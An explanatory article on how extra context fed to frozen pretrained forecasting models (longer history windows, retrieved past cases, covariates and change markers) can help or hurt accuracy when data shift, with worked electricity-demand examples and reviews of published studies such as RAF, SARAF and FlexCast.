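# How added context makes pretrained predictive models fail when the data change, and how to keep it reliable

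## What added context is and what a change in the data does to it

Forecasting uses the recorded past values of a quantity, such as a region's electricity demand, to predict its future values. In *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, Chen and Wang (2026) treat the many forecasting methods as ways to estimate the probability distribution of the future values, given the past values and any further variables. Traditionally, forecasters built a separate model for each task, which Sen and Zhou (2025), in *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners*, describe as slow work that requires expertise. A pretrained predictor replaces most of that work. Its developers train it once on a large and mixed collection of datasets, and other people then apply it to their own data.

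### Pretrained predictors and why people freeze them

Amazon's Chronos-2 is a typical example for time series. It has 120 million parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training), accepts up to 8,192 past time steps and returns up to 1,024 future ones (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, *Chronos-2*, 2026). The first model in Google's TimesFM family had 200 million parameters, and *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023) reported that its accuracy came close to that of models trained separately on each dataset. The newest, TimesFM-3, has 330 million parameters and, according to *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), was trained on more than a trillion time points. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) notes that no peer-reviewed publication has yet described TimesFM-3's design.

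TabPFN does the same for tables, where each row might be a patient or a loan. The user supplies labelled rows, which have known outcomes, along with other rows whose outcomes the model predicts. The version in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) takes up to a million labelled rows.

None of these models changes its parameters for a new dataset. It picks up the relevant pattern from the examples in its input, in a single pass, which goes by the name of in-context learning. *TabClustPFN* (2026) sets out the calculation that TabPFN approximates. Call the labelled rows D and the row in question x. The prediction for its outcome y is

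p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

where π stands for one process that could have generated the table. Each candidate process implies its own prediction for x, and the average gives more weight to the candidates that fit D better. The formula assumes that all the rows come independently from a single process. If x comes from a different one, the weights may suit D perfectly and the prediction can still be wrong.

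Zero-shot use means running a pretrained predictor, without retraining, on a dataset absent from its training data. In practice, the training data sometimes include that dataset. *t0* (2026), which introduces another forecaster, reports that a training collection common to many public models contains the electricity demand of Victoria, Australia, twice, while a forecasting library's user guide tests eight supposedly zero-shot models on the same series. *t0* adds a test on data from 2024, which is later than any real series in the collection.

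The obvious alternative to zero-shot use is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the new data. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks. Fine-tuning requires computation and enough data from the target domain, leaves a separate copy of the model to maintain for each use, and can erase abilities the model had before, especially when the new data are scarce or noisy. The survey also reports mixed results. Fine-tuning on each dataset made a small Chronos model outperform larger zero-shot versions on one benchmark, but in experiments on business-process data the gains were sometimes small and sometimes disappeared.

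Pretrained models can also forecast poorly when used unchanged. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found normalised errors of 7.7% to over 14% for zero-shot forecasts of solar power, wind power and load, and judged them far too high for running a grid. In *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026), Chronos-2 had a mean absolute error of 4.65 on road speeds from Los Angeles, compared with 4.19 for a simple historical average.

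Many users therefore keep the model frozen, with its parameters unchanged, and change its inputs instead. This often improves the forecasts. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, Ansari and colleagues found that giving Chronos-2 access to related series and further variables raised its average improvement over a simple seasonal forecast by 4.1 percentage points. This figure comes from the model's developers, and because it is an average, it doesn't show how often the extra input made forecasts worse.

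### The notation and the forms of context

Let x be the query, that is, the recent window of a series or the table row for which someone wants a prediction. Let f be the frozen model. The plain forecast is f(x). Added context C is anything further that enters the prediction, and the augmented forecast is f(x, C). If y is the outcome and ℓ measures the error, the context helped on this query when

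ℓ(f(x, C), y) < ℓ(f(x), y)

and harmed it when the inequality runs the other way. The comparison matters because a change in the data can raise both errors together, in which case removing C would repair nothing. In some methods C never enters the network at all. *FreshCast* (2026), for instance, builds a second forecast from past cases and moves the frozen model's output part of the way towards it. Here f(x, C) stands for the final result of that step as well.

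The Victorian demand series can illustrate each form that C takes. Let x be the last few days of half-hourly demand.

The simplest addition is a longer history. At half-hourly resolution, Chronos-2's limit of 8,192 steps covers about 170 days, so a full year doesn't fit. An engineer who wants to include last summer can retrieve it instead. A search of stored past cases finds earlier weeks that resemble x, and the model receives them along with their continuations, the values that came next. A compact memory serves the same purpose with less searching. Training condenses the past cases into a small module or a set of typical patterns, and the forecast uses these instead of the cases themselves.

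Covariates are additional variables supplied alongside the one to be forecast. In the Victorian test they are the temperature and an indicator for public holidays. The holiday calendar is known in advance, but tomorrow's temperature must itself be forecast. Jain and Sen give the example of an ice-cream retailer. Given past sales, past promotions and the coming promotion schedule, TimesFM-3 infers the usual lift from the history and raises its sales forecast by about 20% on each planned promotion day. The quality of C matters so much because the model isn't told what a promotion is and has to infer the whole relation from C.

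In tabular form, context is a set of labelled rows, one for each past half-hour, with its temperature, time of day and demand. Context can also be text, such as a notice that a large factory will close. Most pretrained forecasters take only numbers, but Xie and colleagues cite ChronoSteer, which converts written events into instructions for revising a forecast. Finally, the engineer can alter x itself instead of adding to it, by cutting off its oldest part, smoothing it or rescaling it. The forecast is then f(τ(x)), where τ is the transformation. This belongs with the other forms because it also changes what a frozen model receives.

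Xie and colleagues divide the ways of improving a time series model after pretraining into five categories, based on where they intervene: the parameters, the input context, the combination of several models, the output, and the size of the model. The second category, context augmentation, has three families.

- Retrieval augmentation looks up related series or segments at the time of the forecast. An early method, RAF, joins them to the input, and later ones train a component to decide how much each retrieved case should count.
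- Memory augmentation stores domain knowledge in compact form. TS-Memory, for example, trains a small add-on to reproduce the corrections that retrieval would have made, so that no search is necessary later.
- Context transformation is the τ above, whether chosen by search or learned.

They cover less than C does. The survey leaves out prompts that are built anew for each query and have no stored or learned part. It files most covariate methods under parameter adaptation, because older models needed new trainable components to accept covariates. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 accept covariates directly.

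### What can change in the data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that a model or its context came from and the data the model must now predict. Four kinds matter here, and they harm predictions in different ways.

A series can change in level, which is its average, or in amplitude, which is the size of its swings. For example, when a town grows, its demand curve might keep the same daily shape but sit 10% higher.

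A change in the input mix, usually called covariate shift, alters how often each situation occurs, while the same situation still leads to the same outcome. In symbols, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a summer may have twenty days above 35 °C instead of five, while a 36-degree day still produces the same demand as before. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also counts the replacement or recalibration of a sensor as covariate shift, so its use of the term includes many changes of level.

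The same paper calls a change in P(Y | X), the relation between input and outcome, concept shift. For example, after rooftop solar panels are installed, demand on the grid at noon on a sunny day is low, where it used to be ordinary. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) shows a case from real data, in which one electricity customer has nearly the same past window on two occasions but different consumption afterwards. A regime is a stretch of time in which the process stays roughly the same, and a change in P(Y | X) usually marks the start of a new one.

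Contamination by faults is a different kind of change because it affects the record but not the process. For example, a meter might fail and log zeros for three hours. If the engineer marks those hours as missing, Chronos-2 can take that into account. If the engineer leaves the zeros in as ordinary numbers, they look like three hours without demand.

The size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm. Bishi and colleagues ran Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, both frozen and with plain history only, on nine shifts in three traffic datasets, such as weekday to weekend and peak to off-peak. In seven of the nine, accuracy held or improved. The weekend shift in the San Diego data raised the error by up to 29%, although three standard measures of distance gave it the lowest score of that dataset's shifts. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Both models rescale each input window by its own mean and spread,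 so for any a > 0 and any b

f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

If every past and future value rises by b, the forecast also rises by b and the error doesn't change, however large b is. Tests on the released models confirmed this to within small rounding errors. The tests covered only two models and one kind of data, but the algebra holds for any forecaster that rescales in this way.

It also shows that the protection holds only when the whole window and the outcome shift together. A window that spans the change, or that joins fresh data to older cases, has a mean and spread that fit neither part. Added context tends to produce such windows.

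### How the change gets in through the context

Three failures follow from this, and the demand forecast shows each of them. The figures are invented.

A spurious correlation is an association that helps prediction in the context data but does not hold in the data to be predicted. For example, an engineer supplies the holiday indicator but not the temperature. Every holiday in the months that make up C happened to be mild, and demand on those days was 600 MW below normal, 200 MW because offices were shut and 400 MW because air conditioners were off. The next holiday is very hot, so only the office closures reduce demand. The model still subtracts the full 600 MW and its forecast is 400 MW too low, whereas without the indicator it would have been 200 MW too high. More data of the same kind would not help, because the two causes would still occur together. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*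 (2026), a preregistered audit of models that accept covariates, found that this kind of confounding did not disappear as the context grew longer. Tabular models face the same problem. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) counts columns that predict well in the labelled rows and badly in the new ones among the primary failure modes of in-context learning, and deliberately includes such columns in its training data.

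Data from an outdated regime enter a forecast most easily through retrieval. Suppose a factory closed in spring and evening peaks have been 400 MW lower since. Without retrieval, a forecast based on the last few days, all recorded after the closure, is 5,050 MW for a peak that turns out to be 5,000 MW. A search for similar weeks returns some from last year that were followed by peaks of 5,400 MW. These records are accurate, but they predate the closure. A forecast halfway between 5,050 and 5,400 MW is 5,225 MW, which increases the error from 50 to 225 MW. *FreshCast* addresses this failure by writing new observations into its store throughout deployment.

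The third is the anomalous observation. For example, a meter fault last Tuesday evening produced three hours of zeros. A forecast made this Monday from the previous three days does not use those readings. A two-week history lets the model use the weekly pattern, but it also includes the zeros, so the forecast for this Tuesday evening may repeat part of the dip. The error can persist if the model stores the anomaly in memory. Xie and colleagues warn that a detector gets worse at detecting anomalies when it stores abnormal samples as examples of normal behaviour.

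In all three cases, f has the same parameters before and after the change, so a check on the model alone, such as its benchmark score or its accuracy at release, would not reveal the fault. Comparing f(x, C) with f(x) on recent outcomes can reveal it.

In their survey of the literature, Xie and colleagues similarly conclude that the effectiveness of context augmentation depends strongly on the quality of the context, and they rate the whole category as highly sensitive to both noise and the size of the shift. These ratings are qualitative and summarise work available up to April 2026, much of it not peer reviewed, rather than results from a common experiment. The reasons they give are still hard to dispute. Similar windows can have different futures, memories may compress too much or update too slowly, and an aggressive transformation can remove the signal along with the noise. Retrieval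 is also least informative under the shift it is supposed to bridge. A store holds only past data, so it is unlikely to contain a close match for a week from a new regime, and a search that always returns the nearest match will return a poor one. Xie and colleagues therefore call for methods that estimate how reliable a match is and can do without context when no match is good enough.

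## Choosing how much of the series' own history to supply

The simplest context to add is more of the series' own past. The frozen model's input limit sets the longest possible window, but the best window is often shorter.

A longer window averages out noise, because the mean of 400 readings is steadier than the mean of 20, and it contains more repetitions of each cycle for the model to pick up. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), which introduces a pretrained forecaster called PatchTST-FM, reports better accuracy as the window grows from 2,048 to 8,192 steps. The gains were largest for series with long seasons, where a short window may show only the rising half of a cycle and make it look like a trend. A long window may also include a rare event, such as the last power outage, and *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) reports that this helped forecast the next one.

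The drawback appears after a break, when the older part of the window describes a process that has ended.

### What old data are worth after a break

Suppose a series fluctuates around a constant mean with noise of standard deviation σ, and the mean then jumps by δ. Since the jump, n new points have arrived. A forecaster estimates the new mean by averaging those n points together with the m points before them. The older points centre on the wrong value, which pulls the average off by mδ/(n + m). This is the bias. Noise adds a variance of σ²/(n + m), which shrinks as the window grows. The expected squared error is the bias squared plus the variance:

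E(m) = (mδ / (n + m))² + σ² / (n + m)

For 20 new points and a break of size 1, the formula gives:

| Older points kept | Bias² | Variance, σ = 5 | Error, σ = 5 | Error, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

With noise of 5, even 400 outdated points are better than none. With noise of 1, the same 400 points make the error about 18 times larger. Setting the derivative of E to zero gives the best total window:

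n + m = n / (1 − σ² / (2nδ²))

For σ = 5, the best window is 53 points, 33 of them from before the break. For σ = 1 it is 20.5 points, so almost no points from before the break are worth keeping. The formula no longer applies if σ² is at least 2nδ². The error then keeps falling as the window grows, so the whole history is worth using. With σ = 5 and δ = 1, this holds for the first 12 points after the break.

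Including older points can reduce the error by at most σ²/n, which is the whole error without them, but can raise it towards δ², which grows without limit as the break gets larger. The next reading also has its own noise, whichever window is used. With σ = 5 this adds 25 to every error in the table, so the best window only lowers the forecast's expected squared error from 26.25 to 25.86. With σ = 1, keeping 400 old points raises it from 1.05 to 1.91.

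Econometricians have studied this trade-off for decades. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that using data from before a break can be optimal in regression models too. According to *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, the best window also depends on which parameters changed and whether the series became more or less persistent. A gradual change has no single date at which to cut the history. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) found that medium windows of 120 to 240 months worked best for forecasting monthly US inflation one month ahead.

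The formula assumes that every point in the window counts equally, but most forecasting methods weight points unequally. *SynForecast* (2026) generated 300 artificial monthly series twice, with and without a level shift of three times their typical standard deviation. AutoETS, a form of exponential smoothing, used the whole history but gave recent readings more weight, and it lost little accuracy if the shift was at least six months old. NHITS, a neural network that used only the last 18 months, was almost unaffected by shifts before that window but badly affected by shifts within it. Neither model is pretrained, but the results show that the effect of old data depends on how a model weights it as well as on how much of it there is.

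### Whether a frozen model can find the break itself

A pretrained predictor might learn to give outdated points little weight. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) proved in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most pretrained predictors, can do this in a simple setting. Transformers combine information from different positions in the input using a mechanism called attention.

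In this setting the model sees pairs of inputs x and outcomes y. Up to an unknown change point, y is a linear function of x plus noise, and afterwards it is a different linear function plus noise. The ideal method is Bayesian model averaging. For each candidate change point k, it fits a regression to the data after k and obtains a prediction m_k. It then averages these predictions with weights α_k, which favour the better-fitting candidates, as in the calculation that TabPFN approximates:

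ŷ = Σ_k α_k m_k

Dudley and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance, some transformer approximates ŷ to within that tolerance on all inputs of bounded size. Their construction first computes running totals of the quantities that a regression needs. Attention then retrieves the total at each candidate change point k, which is subtracted from the latest total to give the total for the data after k. The remaining layers compute each candidate's prediction and weight. When the change is large compared with the noise, nearly all the weight goes to the true change point, so the data before it have almost no effect on the final prediction.

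Information about the date of the change makes the task easier. The construction uses a separate attention head, a unit that performs one lookup, for each position where the change could have occurred. Without any information about the date, that means one head for every earlier position. A known interval reduces the number to the positions inside it, and an exact date reduces it to one. An exact date also improves the prediction, because the model no longer has to allow for several possible dates.

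The theorem covers only one change point and a linear task, and it shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them or that any released forecaster has them. Dudley and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences of 30 pairs, and these closely matched the ideal methods. At the change, the models without advance notice made errors almost ten times their usual size. A model given the date of the change one step later recovered at once, while a model never given the date needed several more observations. Even that model had an advantage, because the change always fell between positions 10 and 20 in its training data.

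In one variant, the second linear function was nearly the negative of the first, and the informed transformer used the old data to estimate the new function instead of discarding them. Old data may also be useful after real breaks, which often change the level of a series but leave its daily shape intact.

The tests on real data used TabPFN, unchanged, with each time step converted into a table row. The first covered infectious diseases in Thailand around policy changes between 1980 and 2021. The rows for each episode already indicated whether the policy was expected to raise or lower cases, and the researchers added a column giving each row's position relative to the change. The added column reduced the mean absolute error by about 25% for forecasts that started shortly before the change and extended past it. The advantage faded as new observations came in. The context also included other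 episodes with their changes marked, so TabPFN had examples of what the marker meant. A user with a single series and no earlier marked change might not get the same gain.

The second test predicted the next day's federal funds rate and S&P 500 index, using about three years of past days as context. Marking each day with its distance, in business days, from the nearest US central bank interest-rate announcement lowered the average error for both. That average covers all days, so it doesn't show how much the marker helped around the announcements. Dudley and colleagues take both tests as a sign that the limits of their theory matter little in practice. The tests support marking known changes, but they don't show that TabPFN finds unmarked ones in the way the theorem describes.

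### Why the measurements of long windows disagree

Published tests of longer windows appear to contradict each other. *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* (Ahuja, Prateek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3,000-step window raises the error by 68%. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) compares six pretrained models and finds that accuracy mostly held steady or improved with longer windows, though it fell slightly in one case. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (Park, Germain and colleagues, 2025) finds that lengthening the window helped up to about five workdays. In the table, sMAPE is a percentage error relative to the average size of the forecast and the outcome.

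| Study | Model | Data | Window, in steps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | PatchTST, trained on this dataset | ETTh1, hourly readings from an electricity transformer | 720 → 3,000 | MSE 0.385 → 0.647 |
| Ahuja and colleagues | PatchTST, trained for longer | ETTh1 | 720 → 3,000 | MSE 0.395 → 0.426 |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Chronos-T5-Small, pretrained | ETTh1 | 336 → 720 | MSE 0.497 → 0.483 |
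| Michael and colleagues | PatchTST, trained on this dataset | Vehicles per second at a road junction | 180 → 2,460 | sMAPE 31.5% → 52% |
| Michael and colleagues | TimesFM, pretrained | Vehicles per second at a road junction | 180 → 1,260 → 2,460 | sMAPE 36% → 21% → 22.5% |
| Michael and colleagues | Chronos-2, pretrained | Hourly electricity data for Poland | 120 → 624 | sMAPE 6.7% → 4.4% |
| Park and colleagues | TimesFM, pretrained | Office occupancy every 15 minutes | 96 → 480 → 1,920 | falls, then rises sharply |

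Both of the steep increases up to about 3,000 steps come from PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments. It is not pretrained, and the researchers in both studies trained it on the target data. Ahuja and colleagues also found increases of 73% on another electricity-transformer dataset and 277% on exchange rates. But the size of the increase can depend heavily on training. In their appendix, the 68% increase on ETTh1 shrank to about 8% when they trained for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 10 and changed the learning-rate schedule. A longer window also leaves fewer training examples. The 8,640 hours of training data contain about 7,800 examples with a 720-step window and 5,500 with a 3,000-step one.

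Michael and colleagues used a one-layer PatchTST with a single training target for each forecast, the stretch just before the one to be predicted. Lengthening the window therefore added inputs to fit without adding training targets. The paper attributes the collapse to a general weakness of models built for one task, but overfitting in this set-up is a simpler explanation.

Ahuja and colleagues instead blame attention, which they found to be spread almost evenly across the 3,000 steps. On their scale, where 1 means perfectly even, evenness rose from 0.952 at 336 steps to 0.989 at 3,000, so attention was already close to even in the short window. They also report an "effective rank" of 0.1, although they define it as the exponential of an entropy, which can't be below 1. PatchTST-FM succeeds with 8,192 steps, which is further evidence that the architecture alone is not the cause.

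Pretrained models are limited by the longest input they saw in training. The version of TimesFM that Park and colleagues used was trained on inputs of up to 512 steps, and its error rose sharply when they gave it 1,920. Their five-workday result also reflects the data, because they had removed weekends and five days therefore made a complete working week. They tested nothing between five and twenty days, so the best window could be longer than five days.

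None of these comparisons uses windows with a known break inside them. Average performance over many ordinary windows can improve as the windows get longer, even if long windows do badly in the week after a change. *TemporalBench* (2026) gives some indirect evidence of this from language-model agents working on time series. Extra history could help the agents, but the benefit became brittle when a long input mixed different regimes.

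### Training on varied context lengths

If a user shortens the window after a break, the model must still forecast well from what remains. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) developed such a model in *FlexCast*. It trains on sequences of up to 4,096 steps, each with a continuous 10% to 30% hidden at a random position. The model predicts the hidden stretch from the rest, so the amount and position of the visible history vary during training.

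Shen and colleagues tested what this variety contributes by training four versions that always predicted the end of the sequence. The version that was always given 3,376 steps and predicted the next 720 did worst. Varying the length of the history supplied consistently reduced the error, varying the length of the prediction helped less, and varying both worked best.

They then ran one frozen FlexCast model with windows from 512 to 4,096 steps. The error was highest with the shortest windows, reached its minimum near 3,376 steps and rose slightly at 4,096. The rise fits the training design, which left at most about 3,700 steps of a full sequence visible to the model. On ETTh1, one of the datasets, the PatchTST of Ahuja and colleagues had become much worse as its window grew from 720 to 3,000 steps. FlexCast improved over roughly the same range, although it was forecasting 336 steps ahead rather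 than PatchTST's 96.

This training helps a model work with less history, but it doesn't train the model to identify which history is outdated. The paper includes no test with a break, so the user still has to decide where the window should start.

### Choosing the window in practice

The cycles in the data and the input lengths used to train the model help narrow down which history windows to test. For half-hourly electricity demand, one week is 336 steps, so an engineer using Chronos-2 might compare windows of one, two, four, eight and 24 weeks. The longest has 8,064 steps, just within the model's input limit.

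The engineer then compares these windows on recent data. For each of the last few weeks, the engineer makes the forecast that each window would have given at the time and checks it against the outcome. All windows must be tested on the same dates. If a break falls within the test period, the engineer should score the forecasts made before and after it separately, because a long window's better results before the break can hide its failure afterwards.

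A break test helps show where to cut the history. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 points and a break in the middle. The mean of all 500 is halfway between the means of the two halves, so its squared distance from the recent half's mean is a quarter of the squared difference between the two means. If that squared distance exceeds a threshold, the method rejects the long window and uses the last 250 points. *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window* uses reversed CUSUM procedures, which add up deviations backwards from the latest observation until the sum is too large to be chance. With seasonal data, the engineer should remove the usual cycles first, or the test may flag every summer as a break.

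No test finds every harmful break. In the worked example with σ = 5, the mean of the 20 new points has a standard error of 1.12, so a test would usually miss a break of size 1. Such a break would do little harm, since the older points are still useful there. A test can also easily miss a break of 1.5 standard errors, which is more harmful because a very long window across it more than doubles the squared error of the estimated mean. When the evidence is unclear, averaging the forecasts from several windows limits the damage from picking the wrong one.

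An engineer who has found a break can either shorten the window or mark the change. The factory closure lowered evening peaks by 400 MW. If peaks otherwise vary by about 150 MW, the formula implies that no older peak is worth keeping for estimating the new level, even one day after the closure. But a one-day window contains no weekly cycle, and the closure may have left that cycle mostly unchanged. A model that accepts covariates can be given the longer history with an extra column that is 0 before the closure and 1 after it, so it can separate the new level from the old pattern. The evidence for such markers comes from TabPFN, so with Chronos-2 the engineer should compare the marked window with the other candidates.

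The choice also needs to be revisited as data accumulate. A week after the closure, the marked long window may forecast best. After two months, a window that starts at the closure contains eight weekly cycles, and adding the older data may no longer improve the forecast.

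## Choosing which past cases to retrieve

A longer window includes everything between its start and the present, whereas retrieval can skip most of it. Ahuja and colleagues favour retrieval, arguing that the search filters out noise before it reaches the model. This benefit depends on the search finding the right cases. Most searches pick cases that resemble the recent past, but that resemblance is not always a good guide to what comes next.

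### How a past case reaches the forecast

Retrieval draws on a store of past cases, usually built by sliding a window along the past data one step at a time and saving each window with its continuation. For half-hourly demand, the window might be a week (336 readings) and the continuation the following day (48 readings). A year of data yields about 17,000 such pairs.

At forecast time, the search compares the query with every stored window. One common measure of similarity is correlation, which compares shapes and ignores level and amplitude. Another is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent each window. The search returns the k closest windows and their continuations, which are either added to the model's input or used to adjust its finished forecast.

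Tire, Taga and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, put them into the input. Their method, RAF, works with a frozen model:

1. The encoder of Chronos Base, an older relative of Chronos-2, turns the query and the stored windows into embeddings.
2. The search picks the window whose embedding is closest to the query's, along with its continuation. RAF normally uses only this one case.
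3. RAF rescales the retrieved case and the query separately, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. It shifts the retrieved case up or down until its last value meets the query's first value, then joins them in the order window, continuation, query.
5. The model extends the joined series, and RAF converts the result back to the query's own mean and spread.

If demand has grown by 10% since the retrieved week, the rescaling in step 3 removes the difference, but it can't correct for a change in the shape of the daily demand curve. The factory closure lowered only the evening peaks, so a week from before the closure still has evening peaks that are too high relative to the rest of the day.

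A joined case also takes up room that the query's own history could use. A week and the following day occupy 384 steps. That is a small part of Chronos-2's 8,192-step limit, but a model limited to 512 steps would have 128 left, less than three days of recent demand. *RAF* presents an unrelated method with the same name for health data. That method avoids the problem by blending the neighbours' continuations with the finished forecast.

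### Whether a frozen model can use the case

Nothing in the joined series marks the retrieved case as an example, so the model has to match the end of the series to the earlier stretch and continue in the same way. Tire and colleagues prove that a transformer with two attention blocks can do this when the history contains exactly one perfect match. Like the theorem on regime changes, this proves only that suitable parameters exist, and a released model may not have them.

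They therefore tested three sizes of Chronos on artificial signals, using a 30-step query to forecast the next 30 steps. None of the models could do this from the query alone. With a retrieved case, Chronos Small and Chronos Base succeeded, and their errors fell as the match became less noisy. Chronos Mini failed even when the retrieved case was the query itself followed by its true continuation. Anyone joining cases to the input can run this test first, since a model that can't copy an exact match is unlikely to benefit from less accurate matches.

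On 11 real datasets, RAF lowered the average error of Chronos Base by 23% for the whole predicted distribution and by 9% for the point forecast. For Chronos Mini, the reductions were 18% and 6%. In a 2026 revision, Tire and colleagues also tried RAF with three forecasters that are not transformers and found average gains that were negligible or negative.

These averages include some losses. When Chronos Base forecast 10 steps from 75 steps of history, retrieval cut its point-forecast error by 22% on the electricity-transformer data ETTh1 but raised it by 11% on hourly road traffic. This may be because 75 hours is only about three days, so a stored window can look like the query but be followed by a different part of the week.

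The queries were also short, between 10 and 150 steps. In the 75-step test, the model received 75 values without retrieval and 160 with it, so part of the gain may come from the extra input rather than the quality of the match. Retrieval would probably help less for a Chronos-2 user who already supplies thousands of recent steps.

### Similar pasts with different futures

Two similar windows can lead to different outcomes. The process may have changed between them, as it did when the factory closed, or the windows may not contain what determines the outcome. For example, two mild weeks in January can have almost identical demand, but a heatwave may follow one and rain the other.

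*Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (Zhou, Schöner and colleagues, 2026) measures how often similarity is misleading and relates this to stationarity. A series is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its mean and spread, stay the same over time. The standard augmented Dickey–Fuller test checks for one common violation, in which every shock has a permanent effect on the series. By this test, 97.2% of the 321 series in the Electricity dataset are stationary, compared with one of the eight daily exchange rates (12.5%) in the Exchange dataset.

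For each test window of 720 steps, Zhou and colleagues retrieved the ten most correlated windows from the training data. They then correlated the 96 steps after each retrieved window with what followed the test window, and combined the results by neighbour rank. If similarity is a good guide, the closer the neighbour, the more similar its future should be. The rank correlation between neighbour closeness and future similarity was 1.000 on Electricity and 0.285 on Exchange, where many of the retrieved futures had almost no similarity to the real one.

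The figure of 1.000 describes only the order of ten averages, so the closest neighbour had the best future on average but not for every forecast. With only ten points, neither 0.285 nor the 0.515 found for ETTh2, another transformer dataset, can be distinguished from zero. The diagnostic uses correlation, which measures whether the shape carries over but ignores level, so a neighbour can score perfectly even if its continuation is hundreds of megawatts too high.

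### Many neighbours from one episode

Windows that start one step apart are nearly identical. If the best match for the query starts at midnight on a Monday, the window that starts half an hour later shares 335 of its 336 readings with it. The ten best matches may therefore all come from the same week.

Suppose that week led into a heatwave, with a peak of 5,900 MW on the following Monday. All ten continuations contain that same peak, so their average is close to 5,900 MW and they differ little. The forecast rests on one past event, even though it appears to have the support of ten, and if the coming Monday is mild, all ten continuations will be too high.

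A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that k neighbours are worth when the errors of their continuations have an average correlation of ρ:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For ten neighbours with ρ = 0.95, the result is 1.05. The same reasoning applies to the whole store, where the 17,000 windows from a year of demand cover only 52 separate weeks, perhaps a dozen of them in summer.

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum gap between retrieved windows so that none overlap. This makes the cases more independent, but averaging them can still give a forecast that matches none of them. If five cases led to peaks near 5,900 MW and five to peaks near 5,100 MW, the average is 5,500 MW. *Beyond Extrapolation* (2026) warns that such averaging can dilute the variation specific to each case and make forecasts less robust under shift. The average may still minimise the expected squared error,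 but an engineer deciding how much reserve capacity to hold needs to know about both outcomes.

### Adjusting the search to the stability of the data

Zhou and colleagues' method, SARAF, changes how the search scores, selects and averages the cases. It first gives each dataset a stationarity score s between 0 and 1, based on how much the mean and the spread vary between six parts of each window. Exchange scores 0.42 and Electricity 0.86.

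It then scores each stored window by combining its correlation r with the query and a time bonus B:

S = (1 − α)r + αB

The bonus is highest when the window and the query match in hour, weekday and month. The weight α is tuned for each dataset.

SARAF keeps the 100 windows with the highest S. It selects the best of these and draws the others at random, one at a time, with probabilities proportional to exp(Mᵢ), where

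Mᵢ = λSᵢ − (1 − λ) maxⱼ (1 − |Sᵢ − Sⱼ|)

Here i is the candidate and j runs over the windows already selected. The first term favours similarity to the query, and the second penalises candidates that duplicate an earlier choice. The weight λ = 0.3 + 0.6s balances the two terms, so variety counts for more when the dataset is less stable.

Finally, SARAF averages the continuations with weights proportional to

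exp(−(1 − S)² / 2σ²), where σ = 0.30 − 0.25s

On Electricity, a case with S = 0.95 counts about 14 times as much as one with S = 0.80. On Exchange, it counts only 1.6 times as much, because a high score is less predictive of the future there. The method averages the result equally with a small linear model's forecast, and another linear layer produces the final output. Zhou and colleagues train these layers on each dataset, so their main results do not come from a pretrained predictor.

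The selection formula has two weaknesses. First, it treats two windows as duplicates when their scores are close, whether or not they overlap. Two weeks from different years that both score 0.93 count as complete duplicates. Second, the draw is close to uniform. If the scores of the 100 candidates span 0.2, the values of M can differ by at most 0.2, so the most likely candidate is at most 1.22 times as likely to be drawn as the least likely one. In effect, SARAF takes the best match and an almost uniform random sample of the other 99. This does reduce duplication, since the retrieved windows were 14.6% less similar to one another than in a version without the diversity and stationarity steps.

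Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. The figures are MSE, averaged over four forecast lengths:

| Dataset | Full SARAF | No time bonus | No diversity step | Random cases | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.415 | 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| ETTm1 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.359 |
| Exchange | 0.394 | 0.398 | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.411 |
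| Electricity | 0.152 | 0.156 | 0.151 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| Traffic | 0.395 | 0.402 | 0.396 | 0.414 | 0.414 |

The time bonus helps on all five datasets. The diversity step makes almost no difference except on Exchange, where it lowers the error by 1.5%. The choice of cases also matters least on Exchange, where random cases provide about half of the improvement over no retrieval that selected cases provide.

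Another variant dropped the linear forecaster and used only the retrieved continuations. It had the lowest error on Exchange, 0.377, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that retrieval matters more when data are non-stationary. But its error was 1.613 on Electricity, where the retrieved futures were most similar to the real ones. A nearly flat forecast at the latest level would produce this pattern, because it would do badly on series with strong daily cycles and well on exchange rates, where assuming no change is notoriously hard to beat.

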